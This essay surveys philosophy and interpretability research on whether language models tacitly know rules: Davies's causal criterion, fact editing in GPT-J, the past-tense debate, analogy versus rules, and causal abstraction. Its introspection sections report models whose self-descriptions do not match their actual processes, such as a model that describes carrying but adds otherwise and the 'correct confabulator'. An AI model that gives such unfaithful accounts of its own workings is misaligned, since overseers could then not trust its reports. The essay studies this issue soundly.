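An earlier proposal by Jerry Fodor shows why the appeal to causal structure was needed. As Johnson and Lepore explain, Fodor argued in 1968 that if the best simulation of an organism's skill works by running through certain steps, then the organism tacitly knows those steps. But different simulations can match the organism's behaviour equally well, so Fodor's argument needs a further standard for choosing the best one. Davies's criterion supplies one by requiring that the organism itself have causes arranged like the steps.

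The criterion can't distinguish between every pair of equivalent theories. If two theories use their axioms in the same places throughout, they require the same pattern of common causes, so either both meet the criterion or neither does. But it does rule out theories whose pattern differs from the one in the speaker. The list and the word-by-word theory require different patterns, so at most one of them can meet the criterion.

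### Wright's objections

Wright accepted that evidence about learning and loss would be significant but denied that it gave a reason to prefer the word-by-word theory. One could keep the list of 100 meanings and add, as a separate claim about the brain, that a single state helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing "a". The expanded list would account for the same evidence. This raises the question of why we should describe the state in terms of meaning, as tacit knowledge that "a" stands for John.

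*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* gives a reply by Alexander Miller that if a theory has to yield the right meanings to be satisfactory, it is a theory of meaning, whatever terms it is stated in. For an observer of a machine, Wright's objection is less damaging than it looks, because the expanded list already includes the claim that one state lies behind ten answers, and this claim separates guidance from conformity. Calling it the state for John is a further claim, which needs evidence about what happens when someone changes the state.

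Wright also noticed that Evans had counted 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. On Evans's definitions, a speaker with the right dispositions for names and predicates already combines them correctly, so no separate disposition corresponds to the rule of combination. But the theory can't derive any sentence's meaning without that rule. Davies's evidence from revision gives the missing axiom its own causal role. If one correction changes all 100 sentences, they share something in the speaker that can't be the state for "a" or the state for "F".

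Wright also objects to the way Evans defines each disposition in terms of the other. Evans explains knowing a name by referring to the predicates a speaker knows, and knowing a predicate by referring to the names she knows. Wright grants that this reflects how people ordinarily think about understanding words, and that it may be harmless if the aim is only to describe the concepts. But he expects an account of a disposition to specify what it is a disposition to do and when it shows itself, without assuming that we already understand the other disposition. The causal criterion doesn't need these interlocking definitions. An observer can take ten sentences and the speaker's responses to them, and investigate whether one component helps to produce all ten responses, without first deciding what it is to know a predicate.

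Wright's alternative starts from homing pigeons. He suggests that to understand how a pigeon finds its way back from an unfamiliar place, one first writes a program that could guide a device home using cues a pigeon can sense. This can be done from the armchair, but empirical science must then find out whether pigeons embody the program. The pigeon need not know the program's contents, and the states that embody the program need not correspond one-to-one to its axioms.

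This is close to what interpreters of neural networks do when they write down a procedure and look for it in the weights. It is more permissive than Evans's account, which is an advantage if a network spreads one axiom over many parts. But Wright admits that someone still has to explain what it is for a system to "embody" information. A lookup table produces the same answers as the program, so the explanation will have to include a condition on causes, and Davies's criterion is one attempt to state that condition.

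### What would make a rule explicit

Suppose two machines interpret Evans's language word by word. One stores the 21 axioms as lines of text, and a general routine fetches the lines it needs and draws the conclusion. The other has a circuit for each word, wired so that signals from the circuits for "F" and "a" meet in a further circuit that produces "John is bald". Both machines meet Davies's criterion, because in each, one part helps interpret all ten sentences about John. Only the first has the rules explicitly. Its routine reads the line for "a" as an item in a code and could also read other lines in that code, so someone could load the axioms of another language without changing the routine.

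Budding separates two ways of drawing this distinction. One depends on how much interpretation an observer needs to find the rule. The other depends on whether anyone could describe the structure as a rule even in principle, and by that standard the wired machine has explicit rules too. Both standards are useful, but neither determines whether the machine consults the rule. For example, a machine could be reading a coded list of instructions that would take an observer years to decipher.

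Fodor pointed out in the 1980s that even conventional computers do not work by explicit rules alone. A classical symbol-processing machine needs explicit symbols to work on, but the rules by which it changes them may be built into its construction. The first pocket calculators, for example, had hard-wired arithmetic. The digital computer that Turing described also has built-in rules. Its control takes the stored instructions in order without looking up an instruction to do so. Some rules must be built in, because a machine that had to read a rule before doing anything would first need to read a rule for reading.

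So the absence of a stored rule in a network doesn't show that the network works differently from a classical machine, or that no rule guides it. Fodor thought a classical machine needs explicit symbols rather than stored rules, and Davies's doubts about networks also concern explicit symbols.

### Why Davies doubted that networks qualify

One component can process all ten sentences about John only if something activates it whenever the input is such a sentence. This is easy in a conventional program, because the symbol "a" has the same form in every sentence and the program can respond to that form. Davies called such a feature syntactic, by which he meant a physical property, rather than a grammatical one, that all inputs of one kind share and that determines how the system processes them.

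Many networks lack such symbols. They use distributed representation, in which a pattern of activation across many units stands for a word or an idea, and each unit belongs to many patterns. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that these patterns change with context. The pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the one in "a cup of coffee", and there may be no core common to all the coffee patterns. Davies reasoned that, if so, the same component is not guaranteed to respond every time, and the network is not strictly systematic about coffee.

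In 1989 Davies put the same doubt in terms of modules. The word-by-word theory is modular because one can remove or replace the axiom for "a" without changing the rest. A network's weights don't usually divide this way, because the same weights help handle many words. Davies concluded that descriptions of networks as having tacit knowledge are only approximately true. He also saw that this could count against networks as models of the mind, since if human thought is strictly systematic, a network that is only roughly systematic leaves something out.

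Under a strict reading, a distributed network that processes the word "coffee" slightly differently in different sentences fails the criterion, and so does a lookup table with a separate entry for each sentence. But the network may handle new sentences well, while the table can handle only the sentences it lists, and the strict criterion misses this important difference. One could instead measure the degree to which cases share their causes, which would place the network closer to the word-by-word theory than the table. Davies's phrase "approximately true" already suggests this approach.

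### Budding's case for language models

Budding argues that current language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense if one relaxes the requirement of a shared symbol. She divides his account into three constraints and illustrates them with a small network that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" when asked where a famous sight is.

The constraint of semantic description requires that inputs and outputs stand for something. Language models meet it easily, since sentences about the Eiffel Tower stand for something, though neither Davies nor Budding explains in detail what this involves. The constraint does exclude some systems, however. Johnson and Lepore discuss an old objection that if unconscious rules explain speech, they should also explain digestion, since a stomach "accepts" some foods and "rejects" others without being able to say why. The usual answer is that understanding a language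 leads to beliefs, for instance about what a sentence means, while digesting a meal does not. Semantic description would exclude the stomach for a similar reason, since meals don't stand for anything.

Davies's main requirement is causal systematicity. To meet it, Budding's small network would need one causal factor that helps produce "Paris" for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, however it is phrased, and another that does the same for "Berlin" and the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would give the same answers but fail the requirement. Changing one of its internal processes would alter the answer to one prompt, whereas changing a common factor in a systematic network would alter the answers to every prompt about the same landmark. Causal abstraction, a later and more formal version of this idea, requires interventions on a network and on a simpler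 procedure to have matching effects.

Budding weakens the remaining constraint, syntactic structure. She requires only that the network place inputs with similar meanings near one another, not that they all share an identical feature. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, which can be pictured as points in a space with very many dimensions, where words with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Budding argues that this closeness plays the role that Davies gave to the shared symbol, since it lets the network recognise inputs of the same kind and makes it tend to process them similarly.

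She may concede more than she has to in one respect. A typical transformer, the design behind most current language models, starts with the same list of numbers for a given word wherever the word occurs, and the surrounding words change that list only in later layers. So "coffee" does have a constant form at the point of entry. But this doesn't help when two descriptions of one thing have no words in common, and Budding needs closeness in that case.

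Davies's symbol was supposed to determine which component responds, but the closeness of two points does not determine whether they are processed alike. Nearby points may be processed differently if a unit's threshold falls between them, and distant points may be processed in the same way. Only experiments on the network can show whether neighbours share a cause. Budding recognises this, and cites the effects of editing a network as indirect evidence that similar inputs go through similar processing. Her case for the weakened constraint therefore depends a good deal on the same experiments as her case for causal systematicity.

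### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Kevin Meng and colleagues published those experiments, on early language models such as GPT-J, in 2022. They wanted to find out where a model stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and whether they could change it.

To find the place, Meng and colleagues disturbed the model's activations until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris". They then restored the original activations bit by bit and noted which ones brought the right answer back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to certain multilayer perceptron layers in the middle of the model. They suggested that these layers work like a store of keys and values, where the words "Space Needle", for example, act as a key and the layer responds with a value that includes the building's location.

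Meng and colleagues tested this by rewriting an entry. A method called rank-one model editing calculates a new value that will lead the model to answer "Rome", then changes the weights of one middle layer so that the key for the Eiffel Tower, taken at the word "Tower", retrieves the new value. If the old entry was a common factor, the change should affect every prompt about the tower's location, including paraphrases not used in the edit. It should not change the model's answers about where other landmarks are. The edits carried over well to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, though neither result was perfect.

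Budding describes another version, with the tower moved to Berlin, in which the model answered that a person walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Evans's states served only to interpret sentences. Here the changed location goes beyond paraphrase and affects an answer about a walk, so it looks a little more like a belief that serves several projects.

Budding takes the results as preliminary evidence that the edited part of the model functions as a kind of causal common factor, and therefore that at least some language models have tacit knowledge. She cautions that the imperfect scores could mean that some edits missed the common factor, or that such factors have no sharp boundaries in a network whose units each serve several functions. A fact might also be spread over several layers that partly duplicate one another, in which case tracing would find only some of those layers.

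Peter Hase and colleagues raised a more specific difficulty when they replicated the work in 2023. They found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places identified by causal tracing. This would be surprising if the fact were stored in only one layer. They concluded that the place where tracing locates a fact is not always the best place to change it.

Evans's language shows that an edit can succeed even when it is made in the wrong place. An experimenter could take the machine that looks up its 100 sentences in a list and attach a device to its output that replaces "John" with "Harry". The edit would carry over to all ten sentences about John and have no side effects on the other 90. But the device would not store the fact that "a" stands for John, and the machine had no state for "a" before the edit, so the experimenter would have added the common factor.

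Editing a language model is less crude than this, since the edit changes the middle layers and the rest of the model has to turn that change into suitable answers to many different prompts. That is some evidence that those prompts pass through shared processing at or after the point of the edit. It is weaker evidence about how the model produced "Paris" beforehand, because the editing method calculates whatever change produces the desired answer. A successful edit shows that the experimenter can control the answer from that place, and Hase and colleagues found many such places.

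A fact also differs from a rule. Budding counts "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as a semantic rule because it governs the answers to many prompts, which makes it resemble the axiom for a single name in Evans's language. An instruction to carry is more like the rule of combination, which applies whatever the names and predicates are. Editing a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome provides little evidence about whether it has a rule of this second kind. To show that it does, an experimenter would have to change how the model combines what it has stored, and find the same change in its answers about every tower.

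## What behaviour and self-description can show

Editing a network requires access to its weights, which many observers lack. They can only try new inputs or, if the machine is a language model, ask it how it works. New inputs easily expose a machine that relies on a list, as they would with Evans's hundred sentences. But a machine can also handle a new case by comparing it with stored cases, and this often gives sensible answers without any general instruction. Linguists and psychologists have argued about this possibility since 1986, mostly over the past tense of English verbs.

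### The past-tense dispute

Children learning English first use a few common past tenses correctly, such as "came" and "went". Later they add "-ed" to verbs they used to get right, producing "comed" or "camed", and they recover the correct forms only gradually. In the middle stage they can also inflect invented verbs, so a child who has learned to call some action "ricking" will tend to say that someone "ricked". Jean Berko ran such tests in 1958 and took the results as evidence that children unconsciously know a rule, since they can't have memorised the past tense of an invented word.

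In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland tried to produce the same behaviour without a stored rule. Their network connects each of 460 input units directly to each of 460 output units, with no hidden layer. Each unit stands for a combination of sound features, such as a vowel between two consonants that interrupt the breath, as in "came" and many other words. The verb's stem switches on some input units, and each output unit then switches on with a probability that rises with its total weighted input.

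Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on 10 very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for 10 rounds. They then added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's figure of 460 verbs matches the number of input units, but the network was trained on 420 verbs.) When the new verbs were added, performance on the common irregular ones fell. For about 20 rounds, forms with "-ed" were stronger than the correct forms, before the correct forms recovered. Errors like "comed" dominated at first, and errors like "camed" caught up later. Similarly, one study had found that older children make more errors like "camed".

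The test on new verbs was equally important for their argument. For 66 of 72 regular verbs absent from its training, the network gave at least one response above a minimum strength, and the correct past tense was among the responses for 60 of those 66. It also produced "wept" from "weep" and "clung" from "cling", so it had learned some of the patterns among irregular verbs.

Rumelhart and McClelland compared their network to a honeycomb. A rule describes the regular pattern of the cells, but the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, and nothing in the wax contains a statement of the rule. They were arguing against the view that speakers store grammatical rules as statements in a closed-off part of the mind and therefore can't put them into words. So they denied that the network represents the rule explicitly, but accepted that its behaviour roughly conforms to the rule.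 The comparison doesn't settle whether the network has tacit knowledge of the rule in Davies's sense. Training adjusts the thresholds of the output units, and lowering the threshold of a unit for a final "d", for instance, would affect every verb at once.

In 1988 Pinker and Prince replied with eight criticisms in *On Language and Connectionism*. They argued that the network can't represent certain words, can't learn many rules that languages have, can learn rules that no human language has, and fails to master the past tense. The original results give some support to the last point, because the network produced "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "typted" for "type". Rumelhart and McClelland expected that people sometimes make errors like "typted", but thought they were unlikely to make the other two.

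Both sides also appealed to children's errors. The network's "comed" stage began when its vocabulary jumped from 10 verbs to 420, and Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that this exaggerated the growth in a child's vocabulary. Pinker and Prince rejected the network's explanation of the stage in which children say "bringed", and of doubly marked forms such as "ated". But they judged its account of two other patterns indistinguishable from that of rule-based theories: that children seldom add "-ed" to irregular verbs that already end in "t" or "d", and the order in which children learn the different groups of irregular verbs. For those two patterns, even a detailed match with children's errors gives no reason to prefer either account.

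Pinker and Prince also warned against inferring too much from the absence of visible rules, because nobody can point to a rule in the circuit diagram of a computer that is proving theorems. A network might be the hardware that carries out a system of rules, or it might work in a way that the rules describe only roughly. They also saw an intermediate possibility, in which networks process symbols, but not the symbols that linguists would have expected.

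The later debate focused on predictions that would distinguish the two accounts. According to McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, Pinker's position predicts that children will acquire the regular ending suddenly, that it will apply uniformly whatever a verb sounds like or means, and that damage can affect the rule system separately. The network account predicts the opposite in each case. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had "won", although the network's central ideas had spread through the study of language.

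### Cases on which a rule and an analogy disagree

Berko's invented verbs rule out a memorised list of past tenses, but not analogy. Someone who has never heard the verb "rick" can still notice that it sounds like "kick" and "lick" and copy their past tenses. An observer who wants to tell analogy from a rule needs an input for which the two give different outputs.

*CogGym* (2026) reports an item from a number game in which players learn that 15, 39 and 35 belong to a set and judge whether 41 is likely to belong too. The rule "odd numbers" includes 41, but 41 is doubtful if players go by closeness to the examples, which are all in the teens and thirties. Only two of 11 people thought 41 likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, giving as the reason that all the numbers were odd. The item comes from a collection of cases chosen because models and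 people disagree sharply, so it is not typical. It still shows that these models don't judge this case by closeness in size.

Many tests with invented words don't include any such case. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested plurals in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, using 30 invented words in each language, each made by changing the first consonant of a real word. A model that copied the plural of the original word would do as well as one that applied a rule. This didn't matter for the paper's own question, which was whether accuracy depends more on a language's complexity or on its number of speakers.

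Accuracy on real words is even less informative. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained five network designs on Spanish verbs, some of which change their stem in an unusual set of forms. When 90% of the training verbs followed this pattern, all five designs got 88 to 90% of those forms right on real test verbs, but none extended the pattern to invented verbs the way people do.

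### Nouns in "-ity" and "-ness"

English turns adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity" or "-ness", and the choice is much more regular for some adjectives than for others. Adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness", and those in "-able" mostly take "-ity". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" are divided between the two. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) used this variation to test GPT-J, an early language model. Because GPT-J's training text is public, they could give a rule-based model and an analogy-based model the same examples GPT-J had seen, and check which agreed better with it on new words.

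The rule-based model compares pairs of words, turns what they have in common into rules, and scores each rule by how reliably it works. For a new adjective it applies the most reliable rule that fits. The analogy-based model keeps all the examples. It adds up the new adjective's similarity to every adjective that takes "-ity", does the same for "-ness", and chooses the ending with the higher total. Both models come in two versions, one that counts each word once and another that counts every occurrence in the text.

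For the invented adjective "pepulative", both rule-based versions choose "-ity", because their most reliable rule adds it after "-tive". The analogy-based model also chooses "-ity" when it counts each word once, since most similar adjectives take it. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26, so the version that counts every occurrence chooses "-ness". GPT-J also chooses "-ness".

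Hofmann and colleagues tested 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings, after checking that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the training text. They counted the noun that GPT-J gave the higher probability as its choice, and averaged over 12 prompts. The table shows how often each model's choice matched GPT-J's.

| Ending | Invented example | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
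|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

For the two regular endings, all the models make identical predictions, so the test can't separate them. For the other two, the analogy model based on every occurrence agrees with GPT-J most often. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that they had refuted the hypothesis that GPT-J uses rules for these nouns, but the figures in the table don't support so strong a conclusion. With 50 adjectives per ending, the lead over the better rule-based version is about one adjective for "-ive", which is not statistically significant, and about two for "-ous". Even the best model's agreement with GPT-J is closer to the 50% expected by chance than to 100%, so GPT-J may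 well be doing something that neither kind of model captures.

Their other main argument concerns words that occur in GPT-J's training text. If a rule produces "selfishness" afresh each time, it shouldn't matter how often that noun occurs in the text. The researchers took adjectives for which only the "-ity" noun or only the "-ness" noun occurs there, and compared nouns that occur up to 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. GPT-J favoured the noun found in the text more strongly when it was frequent, for every adjective ending and every prompt. The effect was present even for adjectives in "-ish", and was larger for endings whose adjectives are more divided between "-ity" and "-ness".

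This is good evidence that GPT-J stores many individual nouns. It counts against a rule only if we assume that a machine with a rule would not also store the words the rule produces. Linguists often make that assumption about people, but it is less natural for a network trained to predict text, because remembering common words is useful even if the network also has a rule. A network with both a rule and a memory could show the same frequency effect. Since invented words have no frequency, the experiment does not show whether GPT-J applies a rule to new adjectives in "-ish".

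Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the nouns. An analogy model that counts each word once matched the majority's choice most often, 76% of the time for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous". GPT-J matched it 63% and 50% of the time, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, only 44% and 40%. Both language models are several years old, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a more capable model does not always generalise more like people.

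### How much an analogy can contain

An analogy needs a measure of similarity, and its results depend heavily on which features that measure counts. If only the last three letters count, every new adjective in "-ish" matches "selfish" and "foolish" perfectly and therefore takes "-ness". The rule "add -ness after -ish" gives the same results, so the two procedures are extensionally equivalent for these words. The same problem arises in the number game, where a player who compares 41 with the examples but gives great weight to oddness will accept it as readily as one who applies the rule.

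*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) discusses this difficulty in connection with theories that children learn language from stored examples. Critics of those theories had pointed out that choosing what to compare, and how, probably already requires abstraction. A language model learns its measure of similarity during training, so the measure may already contain a regularity that a linguist would write as a rule. The test with "-ity" and "-ness" compared GPT-J with one such measure, based on the form of words. Its results therefore favour that kind of analogy over one kind of rule learner, and are weaker evidence about rules and analogies in general.

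Another approach is to observe the order in which a model learns. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 small through its training and found that it distinguished classes of verbs before it distinguished individual verbs within a class. For example, it separated verbs like "give" and "sell" from verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before it began to separate verbs of the same class. A simple model that counted which words occur together showed the reverse order. Jian and Manning concluded that abstraction plays a key role in how language models learn.

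Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, applied the same criteria to learners that can't abstract. These learners keep a separate record of the words that follow each verb, and nothing learned about one verb affects another. One of them starts by treating all words as equally likely and moves smoothly towards each verb's true pattern. In 85% of 5,400 simulated runs, it appeared to learn classes first.

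A learner that changes gradually will usually meet the criterion for learning a class before the criterion for learning individual verbs. A class counts as learned once verbs are reliably more similar to their own class than to the other, even if all the differences are tiny. Individual verbs count as learned only when the average difference within a class passes a fixed threshold. Houghton and Kapatsinski found that, in another learner, changing only how strongly each observation affects the record could reverse the order. Their result means that the order of learning isn't evidence that GPT-2 does more than memorise, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 only memorises.

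Testing words that have no close neighbours can weaken the case for analogy. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) did this for the choice between "a" and "an", using 500 invented inputs per model. The inputs were newly constructed embeddings rather than strings of letters. They lay about as far from the average as the embeddings of real words but were much less similar to any particular word. For Llama 3.2, the average similarity to the nearest word was 0.23, compared with 0.68 for real words. The models switched their preferred choice as the researchers varied the relevant sound feature. Copying from one close neighbour is a poor explanation of that result, but the researchers had to write the embeddings directly into the models to obtain it.

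### Asking the speaker

The past-tense network could only produce verbs, whereas a language model can answer questions about how it produces them. Quine considered this kind of evidence for human speakers. A grammarian could ask a speaker which division of "dogs chase cats" is the real one. Quine called this suggestion unimaginative and described it as moving in an "oddly warped circle". The grammarian is looking for a test because he doesn't know what would make one division the real one, so he doesn't understand his own question and can't tell what the answer shows.

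Agreement among the speakers would not remove the circularity. Quine compared the case with experiments by the psychologist Smith Stevens, who asked people when one sound was twice as loud as another and found a regular relation between their answers and the physical volume. This could be because people have similar experiences and use "twice as loud" in the same way, or because their experiences differ and their use of the words differs in a way that compensates. Quine found the results instructive but couldn't determine what they showed.

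The same doubt applies to a language model that explains how it adds. Its training text contains many human accounts of carrying, so it could repeat one of them whatever procedure it actually uses. Researchers have found a model that describes carrying but adds by a different method. However, Quine's objection applies only when there is no independent way to check the answer. Experimenters who train a model to follow a rule they chose can compare its answer with that rule.

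### Reports of a known decision rule

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models could then report which tendency they had, although no training example had described it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended the method from broad tendencies to precise numerical rules.

The experiment used 100 invented decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five features, including size and ceiling height. Each feature had a random weight between −100 and 100 that set how much it mattered to him. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for ceiling height and −40 for size, and the flats differ in nothing else. On a scale from 0 to 1, one flat scores 0.9 for height and 0.5 for size, which gives 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.5 = 52. The other scores 0.4 and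 0.1, which gives 28, so Macbeth chooses the first. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were given 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

To check what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues gave them new pairs of options and estimated the weights that best fit their choices. These estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

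The controls rule out several easy explanations. The weights were random, so common sense about what people like in a flat would not help predict them. The models couldn't infer the weights from their own earlier choices, because those were in other conversations. Before the special training, the models' reports correlated with the new weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not put in. For 100 new characters, whose choices depended only on what the models already assumed about them, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest figure researchers have observed for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

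So these reports contain information about how the models choose. It is less clear that they describe the "internal processes" mentioned in the paper's title and abstract, because the researchers calculated the weights from the choices. A machine could choose much as the formula prescribes by comparing each new pair of flats with the pairs it had seen in training. The calculation would then assign it much the same weights, although it never multiplied a height by 80. The correlation shows that the report agrees with a rule that fits the behaviour. In this respect, asking the model adds little to observing it, though asking may be a faster way to learn the rule.

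### Where the report comes from

An accurate self-report may also come from a different source from the choices it describes. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices might, as a side effect, have taught the models to describe themselves correctly without introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a simple example of this. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to use randomly generated labels as the first or second word after certain prompts. When they asked the model what its first or second word was likely to be, it tended to give the right labels, though it had not been trained on such questions. It had learned to associate the labels with the questions as well as with the original prompts.

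Felix Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. A model could do this by working out its answer internally and then reporting some feature of it. That would show that the model has better access to its answers than an outsider has, but not that it can describe how it reaches them.

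Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose two conditions for a convincing test. The first is privileged access, meaning that nobody could produce the correct report from the input alone. They re-examined an experiment in which a model learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from its own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, so that they could no longer be inferred from the meaning of the input, the model's accuracy fell almost to chance. Plunkett's use of random weights meets this condition much better.

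The other condition is that the model must represent its own state as a state of itself. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some total exceeds a threshold could be very accurate without meeting this condition. The condition matters for claims about self-awareness, but an observer trying to identify a model's rules doesn't need it. A fuel gauge doesn't represent itself as a gauge, yet it is good evidence about the tank because the fuel level moves the needle. A model's report could likewise be good evidence if whatever produces its choices also produces the report.

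Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a report grounded if it depends on the process it describes, and faithful if it matches the behaviour. They repeated the experiment with invented characters on open models from the Qwen3 family, and saved copies of the largest model during training. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training covered only choices.

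Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never reported accurately, so a wrong report is poor evidence that a machine lacks the rule. In two of the smaller models the correlation was negative, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain. Quine's condition that a speaker must be able to state a rule to be guided by it fits these models badly. It would imply that the rule came to guide the largest model mostly between the two saved copies, when its reports improved greatly but its choices improved only a little.

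Atkinson and colleagues had to examine the models' internal components to find out whether accurate reports were also grounded. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a single new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means identical patterns. They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the training's effect.

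This suggests that accurate reports tend to share a cause with the choices. But the two groups overlapped, and some models with accurate reports had low similarity, so the measure can't classify every model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights by a mechanism unconnected with its choices. A correct confabulator would pass any test that only compares its choices with its reports.

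## Testing for a rule by intervening inside the network

A model's report can match its choices for the wrong reason, so an observer still has to find out what produces the choices. An observer with access to the activations can change an internal state and check whether the output changes as the supposed procedure predicts. Causal abstraction is a theory of what such an experiment has to show. It expresses Davies's idea that a machine's causes should mirror the structure of a rule as an equation between two models, one of the procedure and one of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a system implements a procedure only if the equation holds under some translation between the two models.

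### Comparing two pairs

The main example is a task that David Premack introduced in 1983 and that researchers who study networks call hierarchical equality. An animal or a child sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Two triangles and two squares count as alike, and so do a triangle with a square and a circle with a star. Two triangles and a circle with a star do not. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, but pigeons have not. Some researchers argued that it requires symbols and that neural networks would fail to generalise on it.

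An obvious procedure compares the objects in the first pair, compares those in the second, and then compares the two results. To write this as a causal model, one lists the variables and gives each a mechanism, which is a function that fixes its value from the values of earlier variables. If the objects are just 0s and 1s, there are seven variables:

- A1, A2, A3 and A4 are the four objects.
- B1 is 1 if A1 = A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4.
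- C is 1 ("alike") if B1 = B2 and 0 ("not alike") otherwise.

For the input (1,1,0,0), B1 and B2 are both 1, so C is 1. An intervention that sets B1 to 0 overrides the mechanism that normally determines B1. C then becomes 0, although the input is unchanged and A1 and A2 are still equal. A lookup table with 16 entries gives the same C as this procedure for every input, but it has no B1 to set. Interventions can therefore distinguish procedures that always produce the same output from the same input.

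### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights of a small network for this task by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit replaces a negative total with zero. If h stands for the units of one hidden layer and k for those of the next, the calculation is:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

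k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = h1 + h2, k4 = h3 + h4

y = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99 × k3 − 0.99 × k4)

The answer is "alike" if y is 0 and "not alike" if y is positive.

The sum h1 + h2 is the size of the difference within the first pair, and h3 + h4 is the same for the second. If both pairs match, every unit and y are 0. If exactly one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither matches, k1 and k2 are 0 and the total of −1.98 becomes 0. So the network gives the right answer for all 16 inputs.

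If the last two weights are printed as +0.99, this must be a misprint, because the input (1,0,1,0) would then give y = 1.98 and the answer "not alike". Neither pair matches, so the correct answer is "alike". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of the network that subtracts the corresponding terms. With inputs of 0 and 1, weights of zero would work too, but the subtraction matters when objects can differ by varying amounts. For the pairs (3,1) and (5,0), the differences are 2 and 5, so k1 + k2 is 3. Subtracting 0.99 × (2 + 5) brings the total below zero, and the network correctly answers "alike".

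### Matching interventions

Comparing the network with the procedure requires a map between their states. The inputs x1 to x4 correspond to A1 to A4. The map translates h1 and h2 into B1 by checking whether they are equal, so (0,0) becomes "same" while (1,0) and (0,1) both become "different". It translates h3 and h4 into B2 in the same way, and y into C. It leaves out the k units, which correspond to nothing in the procedure. According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, every map of this kind combines three operations: leaving out units, grouping units into one variable, and treating several values as one.

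Let L be the network, H the procedure and τ the map. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) on the procedure. "Run" means letting a model calculate all its variables. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention first and runs the procedure instead. The two results must agree. If i only sets the inputs, this requires the right outputs and hidden states that translate into the right B1 and B2. Interventions on the hidden units add the requirement that the rest of the network respond to those states as the procedure's later steps would.

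Interchange interventions are the usual way to test for a rule. The experimenter runs the network on a base input but replaces some activations with the values they take on another input, the source. For example, the base could be (1,1,0,0) and the source (1,0,1,0), with only h1 and h2 replaced.

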